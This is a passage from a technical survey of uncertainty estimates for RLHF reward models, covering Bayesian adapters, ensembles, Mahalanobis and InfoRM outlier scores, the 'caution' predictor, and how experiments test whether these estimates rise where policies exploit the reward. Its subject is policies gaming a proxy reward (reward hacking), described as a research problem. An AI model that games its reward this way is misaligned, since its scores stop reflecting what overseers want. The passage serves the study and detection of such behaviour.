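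In a linear model with dropout rate p, an input z_i with weight w_i contributes p/(1 − p) · (w_i z_i)² to the variance of the score. This contribution depends on the fitted weight but not directly on how much data determined it. In the earlier example, every comparison was between a detailed and a brief answer in the same language. If the fitted weight is 3 for detail and 0 for language, 10 percent dropout gives a standard deviation of 1.0 for detail and zero for language. The uncertainty should be greater for language, because the comparisons provided evidence only about detail. The relationship is more complicated in a deep network, but the dropout rate, which developers choose by hand, still strongly affects u.

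Other methods learn the distribution over adapter weights. *BLoB* (2024) trains a mean and a variance for every entry of the adapter matrix A. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount that barely worsens its fit to a reference dataset. Both then score each input several times with different random weights.

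### The cost of each score

| Method | Adapters to train | Forward passes per response | Backward passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer formula | 1 or none | 1 | 0 |
| Laplace-LoRA, linearized | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace-LoRA, ten sampled weights | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Five adapters | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Five adapters, each with Laplace | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten masks | 1 | 10 | 0 |
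| *BLoB* or training-free noise, ten draws | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A backward pass through a mostly frozen network takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so linearized Laplace-LoRA about doubles the work per response, while running five adapters multiplies it by five. Its variance has no sampling error, whereas a variance estimated from ten random draws has a relative error of 47 percent by the formula of Hahami and colleagues. However, unlike ordinary scoring, the backward pass requires the program to hold the activations of every layer in memory and keep a separate gradient for each response in a batch.

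### Evidence from question answering

Most tests of Bayesian adapters use multiple-choice questions and measure calibration. One measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, June 2026) compares the main methods on Qwen3 models, using ten ensemble members or draws for methods that need several. The benchmark covers question answering about text and images, but not reward models.

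The table puts some of its results next to one from the 2023 study, which used an ensemble of three.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, Winogrande (2023) | Qwen3-0.6B, ARC-Easy (2026) | Qwen3-1.7B, ARC-Easy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 31.2% | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.4% | 16.3% | 8.2% |
| Adapter ensemble | 24.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 2.1% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| *BLoB* | – | 3.3% | 2.3% |
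| Training-free noise | – | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Temperature scaling | – | 4.4% | 2.7% |

Laplace-LoRA did far better than the other methods in the 2023 test and still did well on the smallest Qwen3 model, but on the next larger model its calibration error was nearly twice that of the ordinary adapter. Its accuracy on that model was 90 percent, so overconfidence alone could not explain an error above 10 points, and Laplace-LoRA must have been underconfident on many questions.

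Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Laplace-LoRA is inconsistent across datasets. It was also the only Bayesian method that failed to improve the predicted probabilities in a test of active learning, where the model chooses ten new examples to label in each round. They suspect that so little data gives a poor estimate of the curvature. Reward models are normally trained on far more data, but as the Winogrande training set grew from 160 to about 10,000 questions, all methods, Bayesian or not, converged to similar results.

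They also found that Laplace-LoRA needed much more memory than the other methods when making predictions, and that this got worse quickly as models grew. This doesn't conflict with the 2023 study, which found low overhead for fine-tuning. The problem should be milder for reward models, which need only one gradient, than for multiple-choice models, which need one for every possible answer.

Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by one number fitted to held-out data, was competitive with the Bayesian methods. Dividing every reward by the same number can improve the predicted preferences, but it doesn't change which response scores highest and provides no uncertainty estimate u. A method could therefore do well on these calibration tests without helping to distinguish reliable rewards from unreliable ones, which a penalty on exploitation needs to do.

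Tests on unfamiliar inputs are more relevant. In the 2023 study, a model fine-tuned on elementary science questions had a calibration error of 35.2 percent on law questions. Laplace-LoRA reduced this the most, to 24.7 percent, compared with 32.7 for the ensemble and 34.2 for dropout, but the model was still badly overconfident. On medical images with heavy added noise, Samplawski and colleagues found that models with ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while those with Laplace-LoRA or the learned distributions became less certain, as did those with temperature scaling.

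*RewardUQ* does test reward models, and it found that the size of the network and its starting weights affected the results most.

### A Gaussian around one solution

The derivation assumes that training has reached the posterior mode. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning used no weight decay and the researchers chose τ afterwards, so the trained weights were not the mode under that prior. If an adapter can rank every training pair correctly, the likelihood on its own has no maximum, because widening the score gap within each pair always reduces the loss. The Gaussian is then centred on whatever weights the adapter had when training stopped.

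A more basic limit is that the Gaussian describes only weights near θ̂. Missing the other mode in the two-weight example, at a = b = −1, does no harm because it gives the same scores, but other modes may represent different rules. Suppose that in the training data longer answers always have more headings, and that a network can fit the labels by rewarding either length or headings, with no equally good solution in between. A short answer full of headings might score 1 under the length rule and 4 under the headings rule, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each. Laplace-LoRA gives u = 0.2 whichever rule the network has learned. If both rules are equally plausible, the standard deviation across both is 1.51.

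An ensemble can detect this if its members learn different rules, which is less likely when every adapter starts as the same function. Combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble would help only if the variance included the disagreement between members.

The frozen weights also contribute nothing to Λ, which amounts to treating their pretrained values as certain. A distribution over one network's adapter therefore cannot represent the disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

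Responses that exploit a reward model may also be too far from the training data for an approximation based on local curvature to be accurate. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a more flexible distribution during training and reports its largest calibration gains under distribution shift. It also finds that methods applied after training remain effective for small shifts, and it leaves RLHF to future work.

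## Distance and outlier scores in the reward model's representation space

A Bayesian adapter expresses unfamiliarity as a range of plausible scores, but it needs a curvature matrix and usually a backward pass for every response. Distance and outlier scores avoid both by comparing the response's embedding with a reference set of responses that count as familiar. The arithmetic is simple, so most problems come from the choice of reference set or the embedding itself.

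### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats every direction alike, even though embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the embeddings in the reference set and C is their covariance matrix, then

D(e) = √( (e − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e − μ) )

With one coordinate, D is the number of standard deviations between e and the mean. With several, D also depends on how the coordinates vary together. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, answer length and number of facts, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set. Longer answers usually contain more facts, so the two have a correlation of 0.8.

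| Response | Length | Facts | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, many facts | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Long, few facts | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| Short, many facts | −2 | 2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The padded answer in the second row breaks the usual relation between length and facts, so its D is three times that of the long, informative answer. But the short answer full of facts has the same D as the padded one, though many readers would like it best. A large D means that a response is unusual, but not whether the reward model scores it too high, too low or correctly.

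### The link to the final-layer formula

The final-layer formula √(eᵀM⁻¹e) is a close relative. Suppose every embedding has an extra coordinate fixed at 1, as in a linear model with an intercept, and the prior precision τ is negligible. If M and D both come from the same n embeddings, then

eᵀM⁻¹e = (1 + D²) / n

The two formulas therefore rank responses identically, but only the final-layer formula's value shrinks as training data is added. For the padded answer, it gives 0.64 with 100 training embeddings and 0.064 with 10,000. D is 6.32 in both cases, because a covariance is an average and doesn't grow with sample size.

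So D is not strictly an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If a developer collects a hundred times as much preference data, they learn much more about the reward function, but D stays about the same. D also isn't in units of reward, so the penalty coefficient λ has to convert it, and a value of λ that suits one reward model may be much too cautious for another trained on more data.

### InfoRM's compressed representation

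An ordinary reward model's embedding has thousands of coordinates. Many of them may have little to do with quality, but D rises when any of them has an unusual value. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to discard such information using an information bottleneck, a narrow, noisy intermediate layer that passes on only what helps to predict the preference.

For each response, the language model outputs a mean m_i and a standard deviation s_i for each of 128 coordinates. The program then draws a latent vector z with coordinates z_i = m_i + s_i·ε_i, where ε_i is standard normal noise, and a small network computes the reward from z. For a comparison, the loss is

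−log σ( r̂(z⁺) − r̂(z⁻) ) + w · [ K(x,y⁺) + K(x,y⁻) ]

K(x,y) = ½ Σ_i ( m_i² + s_i² − 1 − log s_i² )

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. K is the KL divergence of the latent distribution from a standard normal one, and is separate from the KL term that restrains the policy. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response carries no information and adds nothing to K. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 to K, which adds 0.23 to the loss at w = 0.1, the value that worked best. Training retains such a coordinate only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by at least that much.

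The justification comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Miao and colleagues want z to have high mutual information with the preference label and low mutual information with the rest of the text. They can't compute the second directly, but the average of K equals the mutual information between the text and z plus a term that is never negative. Reducing that average therefore lowers an upper bound on how much information z retains about the text.

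The bottleneck seems to help the reward model itself, though less with stronger base models. With Llama-2-7B as the base, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.9 to 68.7 percent, but with Qwen2.5-7B it rose only from 77.3 to 78.5. On held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, reward models with and without the bottleneck were usually within half a point of each other.

The main benefit for outlier detection is that the K term pulls all responses towards one compact cluster in the latent space, where outliers are easier to see. Miao and colleagues use their detection method only in this space because outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding were often not responses that exploited the reward model.

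### The cluster separation index

The 2024 paper turns this into a warning signal for a whole policy. The program collects many of the policy's responses, computes their latent vectors and groups them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions without being told how many there are. For each cluster it takes the centre and finds the nearest output of the reference policy. The cluster separation index is

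CSI = Σ_j n_j · d_j

where n_j is the number of responses in cluster j and d_j is the Euclidean distance from its centre to that nearest output. If 900 responses form a cluster at distance 0.2 and 100 form one at distance 5, the index is 180 + 500 = 680, and the smaller cluster accounts for most of it.

Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. They also used InfoRM's latent space to monitor policies trained against ordinary reward models, so the latent space doesn't have to come from the reward model that the policy is optimizing.

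The index can't serve as u because it gives one number for a batch, and a penalty needs one for each response. It may also miss isolated outliers, since DBSCAN assigns scattered points to no cluster and the formula sums only over clusters. Miao and colleagues note that the signal is somewhat delayed and requires running the policy on test prompts.

### A penalty and a test in the latent space

A year later, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the Mahalanobis distance of each response. Their penalized reward is

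r̂(x,y) − λ · D(z)

where μ and C come from the latent vectors of the reference policy's outputs. They computed both once before training. With 128 coordinates, each evaluation takes about 16,000 multiplications, roughly a thousandth of what the final-layer formula needs for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. In their comparison, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate exploited responses from ordinary ones in this space, and Mahalanobis distance did.

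If the 128-dimensional latent vectors are normally distributed, the squared distance D² is a sum of 128 squared standard normal variables. It therefore averages 128, and D is usually close to 11.3, so almost no reference output lies near the mean. The penalty is smallest at the mean, so with λ = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, a policy would gain about 1.1 points by moving there from a typical distance. The penalty thus discourages outliers but also favours responses that are closer to the mean than the reference policy's own. A penalty that started only above the typical distance would avoid this.

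Under the same normality assumption, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the space has dimensions, which gives a significance test. A response counts as an outlier if its p-value, the chance that a reference response would be at least as far out, is below 0.01. In 128 dimensions this means D² above 168, or D above 13.0. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. Like the cluster index, it describes a whole policy, and it is used for early stopping and for choosing settings such as λ.

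More than the nominal 1 percent of ordinary responses can exceed the threshold, for two reasons. First, Miao and colleagues remove reference responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid to make the data look more normal. The estimated covariance is then too small, and ordinary responses from the removed fringe count as outliers. Second, estimating the covariance introduces error, because a 128-dimensional covariance matrix has 8,256 separate entries. If μ and C came from 1,000 reference responses, about 14 percent of new responses from the same normal distribution would exceed the threshold. A developer could correct for both effects by measuring the share of fresh reference outputs that exceed the threshold and using that as the baseline.

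### Caution: prediction error as a distance

A covariance matrix describes familiar responses as one ellipsoid. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead uses a neural network, which can in principle learn a more complicated shape. The paper adapts random network distillation, an exploration technique from reinforcement learning in which a predictor network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized target network on situations the agent has already met. The predictor's error is large in new situations, and the agent receives it as a bonus for exploring. The paper's method, called caution, subtracts the error from the reward instead and uses part of the reward model as the target network.

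Let T(x,y) be the hidden state at an early layer of the frozen reward model, the tenth in the main experiments. A separate, usually smaller network P learns to output the same vector from the same text. Its training minimizes the average of ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖² over typical responses, which need no labels. The uncertainty estimate is the same squared error on a new response:

u(x,y) = ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²

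The reward model computes T anyway, so the extra computation is one pass through P. Yu and colleagues rescaled both r̂ and u to have mean 0 and variance 1 before combining them.

A linear example shows why the error grows on unfamiliar responses. Suppose the target outputs 0.5 times a response's detail coordinate plus 1.1 times its language coordinate, and the predictor starts with random weights of −0.2 and 0.3. If every training response has a language coordinate of 0, training moves the first weight to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.3. On a response with language coordinate b, the squared error is then (0.3 − 1.1)²·b², which is 0.64 for b = 1 and 2.56 for b = 2. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* rely on the same effect, but they use 20 small heads instead of one predictor and a fixed target.

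Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks and for a simple network with one hidden layer, and conclude that caution improves best-of-N selection. They assume that the proxy reward is exactly right in the directions that the predictor's training data covers and wrong only in others, and that the candidate responses vary in those other directions. In the experiments, though, the same policy produced the candidates and the training data, so any odd response that the policy can write may also appear in the training data. A flexible enough predictor with enough samples would learn to reproduce the target on those responses too, and the penalty would vanish.

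### What the design tests found

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and trained the predictor on the policy's answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They judged each design by the accuracy of the answer chosen from 512 candidates. They first compared choices of target.

| Share of weight on u | Reward-model features | Random features |
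|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (u only) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

A share of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4 on the rescaled scores. Reward-model features did better than random features at every setting that used u. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to represent something meaningful about the task. Random features presumably vary with many differences in wording that don't matter, so a large error on them is a weaker sign of trouble. The result also leaves a gap in the theory, since the proof is about random targets, not reward-model features.

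The other comparison varied the predictor. Some versions were lightweight, while others used the full architecture of the target.

| Predictor | Reconstruction loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight, trainable word embeddings | 0.242 | 82.2% |
| Lightweight, frozen word embeddings | 0.246 | 81.3% |
| Lightweight, separate word embeddings | 0.255 | 81.8% |
| Lightweight, no projection layer | 0.281 | 81.3% |
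| Full, trainable word embeddings | 0.127 | 80.2% |
| Full, frozen word embeddings | 0.127 | 78.4% |

The full predictors reproduced the features about twice as well but led to worse choices. Yu and colleagues think that a predictor can become so good that it also reconstructs the features of unfamiliar responses. This would make sense if the policy's samples already contain the odd responses, because a small predictor has to reconstruct the rare ones poorly, and the resulting error is what identifies them. However, the evidence is thin. Among the four lightweight predictors, lower loss did not tend to lead to worse choices, and the one with the lowest loss did best. The test also measures the accuracy of the final answers, which is only indirect evidence about how well the predictors detect unfamiliar responses.

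A developer can't tune the predictor by its training loss. The right capacity depends on how rare bad responses are in the sample, and finding it requires a measure of true quality. In mathematics, developers can check responses against correct answers, but open-ended writing has no equally easy measure.

### Which responses count as familiar

If u measures distance from the preference data, a large value means that the reward model was trained on few responses like this one, so its score is an extrapolation. Distance from the reference policy's outputs instead measures how far the policy has moved, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. Penalizing that distance limits drift, as the KL term does, but measures it in the reward model's features rather than in word probabilities.

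Final-layer formulas use the preference data, while the cluster index, the latent penalty, the outlier probability and caution all use the reference policy's outputs. For caution, Yu and colleagues call these outputs a stand-in for the reward model's training distribution. That description is fair if the compared responses came from the reference policy, as in the gold-proxy experiments of Gao and colleagues, but it fits poorly if a developer uses a public reward model or preference dataset with a different policy.

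Suppose the reference policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the answers in the preference data, which come from several models, average 400 words with a standard deviation of 200. A 500-word answer is then six standard deviations from the reference policy's mean but only half a standard deviation from the preference data's mean. The reward model was trained on many such answers, and its high scores for them may be correct, but a drift penalty still discourages the policy from producing them.

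The opposite case is more dangerous. If the reference policy answers French prompts in French but all the preference data is in English, French answers get almost no penalty because they are typical of the reference policy, even though the reward model was never trained to score them.

The two distances also diverge over time if developers collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, as some do. The distance from the preference data falls because that data now includes such outputs, while the distance from the original reference policy's outputs stays the same.

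Miao and colleagues present the latent penalty as equivalent to pessimism about the reward, which would make it more than a constraint on drift. Like the final-layer bound, their proof starts from a confidence region for the reward weights. The shape of that region depends on a matrix of differences, Σ_i (e_i⁺ − e_i⁻)(e_i⁺ − e_i⁻)ᵀ. They replace this matrix with twice the corresponding matrix for the reference policy's outputs.

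The replacement is valid if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, are independent of each other and have embeddings that average zero. The paper's experiments don't meet the first condition, because the reference policy was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset of responses by other models. Independence is also doubtful, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons between answers in the same language, the effect of language would wrongly appear well determined under the replacement matrix, as it does under M. The proof also assumes a linear reward, whereas InfoRM computes the reward from z with a small nonlinear network.

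A drift penalty can still be useful. Miao and colleagues argue that it leaves the policy more freedom than the KL term, which is plausible because rewording an answer can greatly change its probability under the reference policy while barely changing z. The penalty also applies to each response separately, so a policy that gives the same typical answer every time receives only a small penalty, even though its KL divergence from the reference may be large.

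In best-of-N sampling, every candidate comes from the reference policy, so "drift" can only mean that a response is rare among its samples, and caution means preferring typical answers. Choosing by u alone gave 79.8 percent accuracy with 512 candidates on GSM8K, slightly more than the reward model's best result at any number of candidates (78.9 percent). An estimate of the reward model's error shouldn't, by itself, select answers as well as the reward does. It probably did so here because this policy's typical solutions are often correct. On problems where the typical solution is wrong, the same preference would favour the wrong answer.

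### Feature collapse

A distance score, like a final-layer formula, misses any difference between inputs that the embedding has lost, whichever reference set a developer chooses. In feature collapse, a network maps dissimilar inputs to nearly the same embedding. For example, if all the polite answers in the training data won their comparisons, a reward model can map every polite answer to the same region. A polite answer full of invented facts then gets about the same distance score as an honest one.

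InfoRM deliberately encourages such collapse. Discarding features that don't affect quality is harmless, and it also removes them from the reward, so a policy can no longer exploit them. But the bottleneck learns which features are relevant only from the training comparisons, so it may also discard features that affect quality but never determined which response was preferred. Caution may have less of this problem because it uses an early layer, which usually retains more of the input, but u then also responds to differences that don't affect the reward.

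One remedy, developed mainly for image classifiers, is to train the network to roughly preserve distances. Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, and multiplies the result by a chosen limit c. By itself, this limits how much the matrix can stretch distances, but not how much it can shrink them. With c = 1, a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 becomes one with singular values 1 and about 0.03, which still nearly erases differences in the second direction.

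The protection against collapse comes from combining the limit with residual connections, in which a block adds its output g(v) to its input v. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, then for any two inputs v and v′

‖ (v + g(v)) − (v′ + g(v′)) ‖ ≥ (1 − c) · ‖v − v′‖

because g can cancel at most a share c of the difference. No single block can then merge two distinct inputs.

For large reward models this guarantee is weak. A 32-layer transformer has 64 residual blocks, so even with c = 0.05 the lower limit on the final distance is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent of the original. With c = 0.5 it is practically zero. Ordinary attention layers have no limit on how much they can stretch distances over all possible inputs, and rescaling the matrices of a pretrained network would change what it computes. InfoRM's step from thousands of coordinates to 128 has no residual connection.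 Neither InfoRM nor caution constrains its network in this way.

Preserving distances between inputs also helps only if the inputs are far apart. An answer with the wrong year differs from the correct answer in one number, so a network that preserved every distance would still place the two close together, and both would count as familiar.

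## Whether the estimates rise where policies exploit the reward

A penalty helps only if u is larger where the score is too high. Final-layer formulas, Bayesian adapters and distance scores mainly measure how unfamiliar a response is, and reward models that predict their own spread mainly measure how much raters disagree. Only experiments can show whether u also rises on responses that exploit the reward model, and few have tested this directly.

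### Unfamiliar responses and inflated scores

A response can be familiar or unfamiliar to the reward model, and its score can be roughly correct or inflated.

| | Correct score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar response | A clear recipe. u is low, and no penalty is needed. | A recipe padded to a length that often won in training. u is low, so the penalty misses it. |
| Unfamiliar response | A short, original proof. u is high, so the penalty discourages a good answer. | A loop of phrases about integrity and quality. u should be high, so the penalty works. |

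The looping answer resembles the one Yang and colleagues found after long training. Penalties on unfamiliarity work well in such cases. But an unfamiliarity score distinguishes the table's two rows, when the penalty should distinguish its columns.

How much this matters depends on how often unfamiliar responses are also overrated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 high-scoring responses are unfamiliar and 60 percent of those have inflated scores, compared with 20 percent of the 700 familiar ones. A penalty on unfamiliarity then lowers 180 inflated scores and leaves the other 140 unchanged. It also lowers 120 correct scores, some of which may belong to the improved responses the developer hoped optimization would find.

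When a response resembles the training data but its reward is inflated, for example because the reward model has learned to favor length, more preference data lowers the final-layer uncertainty estimate without reducing the error. As datasets grow, a larger share of the remaining error should therefore come from responses with a low uncertainty estimate u.

Many tests of uncertainty estimates, including the one by Sun and colleagues, use unfamiliar datasets instead of responses that exploit the reward model. A higher u on these datasets shows that the estimate rises on unfamiliar data, but not that it rises when a response exploits the reward.

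### What a convincing test looks like

Calibration on held-out pairs is the easiest test to run, but it provides the weakest evidence. Held-out pairs usually resemble the training pairs, so they contain few of the responses that a heavily optimized policy writes. Calibration also concerns the predicted preference rather than the uncertainty estimate u, so a model that gives every response the same u can be perfectly calibrated.

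Measuring error on the policy's own samples is better. In a gold-proxy experiment, researchers can compute each response's overestimate, g(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y), and check whether it is larger where the uncertainty estimate u is larger. But changes in the policy during training can create a correlation between u and g that a penalty can't use. Suppose researchers log two responses at each of three training steps.

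| Training step | Response | u | Overestimate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| 100 | B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 500 | C | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 500 | D | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | E | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | F | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The averages at the three steps have a correlation of 1.00, and all six responses together have a correlation of 0.62. Yet at every step the more overrated response has the lower u, so a penalty would push the policy towards it. The law of total covariance separates the two effects. With t for the training step,

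Cov(u, g) = E_t[ Cov(u, g | t) ] + Cov_t( E[u | t], E[g | t] )

In the example, the first term is −0.15 and the second, a shared time trend, is 0.67. During long training the policy drifts away from the reference and its scores become more inflated, so any quantity that grows with drift, such as the KL divergence or the step number, will correlate with g.

Developers can still use such a trend to decide when to stop training, as Miao and colleagues do with their cluster separation index and outlier probability. A penalty requires more, because it must distinguish between responses the current policy could produce.

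The most convincing test therefore compares responses from the same training step. Ideally, the responses also answer the same prompt, since an unusual prompt can raise u for all of them.

Even within a step, a positive correlation between u and g can mislead, because high scores tend to be overestimates. In the model of Gao and colleagues, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, the correlation between the proxy reward and its own error is

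√( Var(Z) / ( Var(r*) + Var(Z) ) )

This is 0.71 if noise and true quality have equal variance. By that standard r̂ would itself be an excellent uncertainty estimate. But subtracting a fraction of r̂ from r̂ leaves the ranking unchanged. A cleaner check fits

E[ r* | r̂, u ] ≈ a + b·r̂ − c·u

to responses from one step. The estimate adds information only if c is positive, which means that among responses with equal scores, the uncertain ones are worse. The ratio c/b is then the λ that makes the penalized reward r̂ − λu the best linear predictor of the gold reward.

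### Good calibration with a weak error signal

In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each member started from the same pretrained network, with a new random output layer and its own resampled version of the data. The predicted preferences were well calibrated, but the uncertainty estimates were poor at detecting errors.

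To test the uncertainty estimate, they trained an oracle on all the human comparisons. They then drew labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so that the label noise was known exactly, and trained the ensembles on part of the data with these labels. For each pair, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

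The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. If the two quantities follow a roughly normal relationship, the more uncertain of two random pairs has the larger error about 58 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and 62 percent at 0.36, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The signal was also too weak to help select training data. Using the ensemble to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label produced a reward model no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained network. They add that, judging by the upward trend, ensembles of thousands of members might be good enough.

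These are small models from 2022, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the test covered only summaries. It also measured uncertainty about preferences, whereas a penalty needs uncertainty about scores. If three members put a response 4, 6 and 8 points ahead of another, their predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the leads are −2, 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.38, although the leads are equally spread in both cases. Variance in probabilities is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty about responses with very high scores, which are the ones an optimizer selects.

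### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods under one procedure. The Bayesian linear head and the ensemble of 20 small heads leave the underlying network frozen. The third method is an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, and the fourth is Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, applied to a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons. A response's score is then a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy.

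The base models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the adapter ensemble and dropout were too computationally demanding to run on models above 4 billion. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

A prediction counts as confident if the confidence intervals of the two responses in a pair don't overlap. Let w be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, C₊ the share it ranks correctly and confidently, and C₋ the share it ranks wrongly but confidently. The ranking score is

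C₊ / ( w + α(1 − w) ) − C₋ / ( (1 − w) + αw )

With α = 0, the score depends only on the confidence rates among right and wrong rankings, and with α = 1, it is C₊ − C₋. The comparison uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

No method consistently performed best, and the size and starting weights of the base model mattered most. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As size increased, confident wrong rankings decreased more slowly than confident correct rankings increased.

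Accuracy alone can account for part of these differences, as three made-up reward models show.

| Reward model | Ranked correctly | Correct and confident | Wrong but confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, less accurate | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| No uncertainty, more accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |
| With intervals, less accurate | 80% | 70% | 5% | 0.69 |

A better starting network can thus raise the ranking score without any improvement in u. *RewardUQ* reports the score's components separately, and the networks tuned for rewards had higher accuracy and more confidence in their correct rankings.

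A more serious problem for a penalty is that a method can match the result in the last row even if u doesn't vary. If every response has the same u, the intervals don't overlap whenever the lead in score exceeds a fixed threshold. If the wrong rankings mostly have small leads, this constant u gives the same 0.69. But subtracting a constant from every score never changes which response wins, so a method can do well in this comparison and be useless as a penalty.

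The calibration results also leave open whether the estimates rise where policies exploit the reward. On the two models examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 for the predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the confidence bounds. But the error for the bounds counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so bounds that are wide enough always have zero error. The bounds from the ensemble of small heads became much less reliable on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter network.

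*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the many other things that affect a training run. This is reasonable if the alternative is to train a policy against every penalty. But researchers can use less compute by training one policy against an ordinary reward model, saving its responses, and scoring them with every method. The estimates then can't affect the policy, and every method is tested on the same exploited responses.

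### Tracking the gap during reinforcement learning

Zhang, Ton and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 with their final-layer estimate. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. For each dataset, they trained a gold model with 13 billion parameters and used it to label comparisons, reversing 30 percent of the labels to imitate human error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on these labels and optimized a policy of the same size against it for 1,500 PPO steps. They set the KL coefficient β to zero to cause the most severe overoptimization.

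Every 10 steps, the researchers logged the policy's responses and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and several uncertainty estimates. They compared the final-layer estimate with two ensembles. One had three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are roughly as large as the single proxy. The other had three 7-billion-parameter models, and they included it only for completeness because it needs far more compute.

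On both datasets, the final-layer estimate rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. The 3-billion-parameter ensemble's uncertainty tracked the gap less closely, especially on TL;DR, where it didn't rise steadily. Using five small models instead of three didn't help.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues describe these relationships as trends across training steps. They plot them but give no correlation coefficients in the text, and they don't analyse responses from the same step separately, so the result doesn't rule out a shared time trend. The 150 logging points also aren't 150 independent observations, because each policy differs only slightly from the one before.

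The timing provides somewhat better evidence. On TL;DR, the Gaussian-process estimate rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, but the final-layer estimate stayed low. If the final-layer estimate measured only how long training had lasted, it would have risen too. The Gaussian-process estimate apparently rose because the responses were new, even though they were scored correctly, and penalizing such responses does harm. On the dialogue data, the two estimates behaved much alike, so only one dataset shows an advantage for the final-layer estimate.

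The comparison with the small ensemble is also indirect, because the gap in the plots is the error of the 7-billion-parameter proxy, which is not a member of the 3-billion-parameter ensemble. Disagreement between the small models estimates their own errors, and it might track those better. Zhang, Ton and colleagues suggest that the small models learned the preferences less well. This supports using one large reward model when memory is limited, but it is little evidence of how well disagreement estimates error.

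The gap is measured as a difference between two rewards, so it depends on their scales. With 30 percent of labels reversed, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly never predicts a preference above 70 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. The gold model's leads have no such limit. If both rewards rise together but on different scales, the gap changes even if the proxy ranks every response correctly. Comparing u with ranking errors would avoid this problem.

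The choice of gold model can also make an estimate look better than it is. On TL;DR, the gold model and the proxy are both LLaMA models, so they probably share some errors from pretraining. Any error they share cancels out in r̂ − r*. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem. They found more exploitation when they judged policies with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the proxies' preference data, than with a reward model larger than the proxies but trained on the same data.

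### Evidence from candidates of one policy

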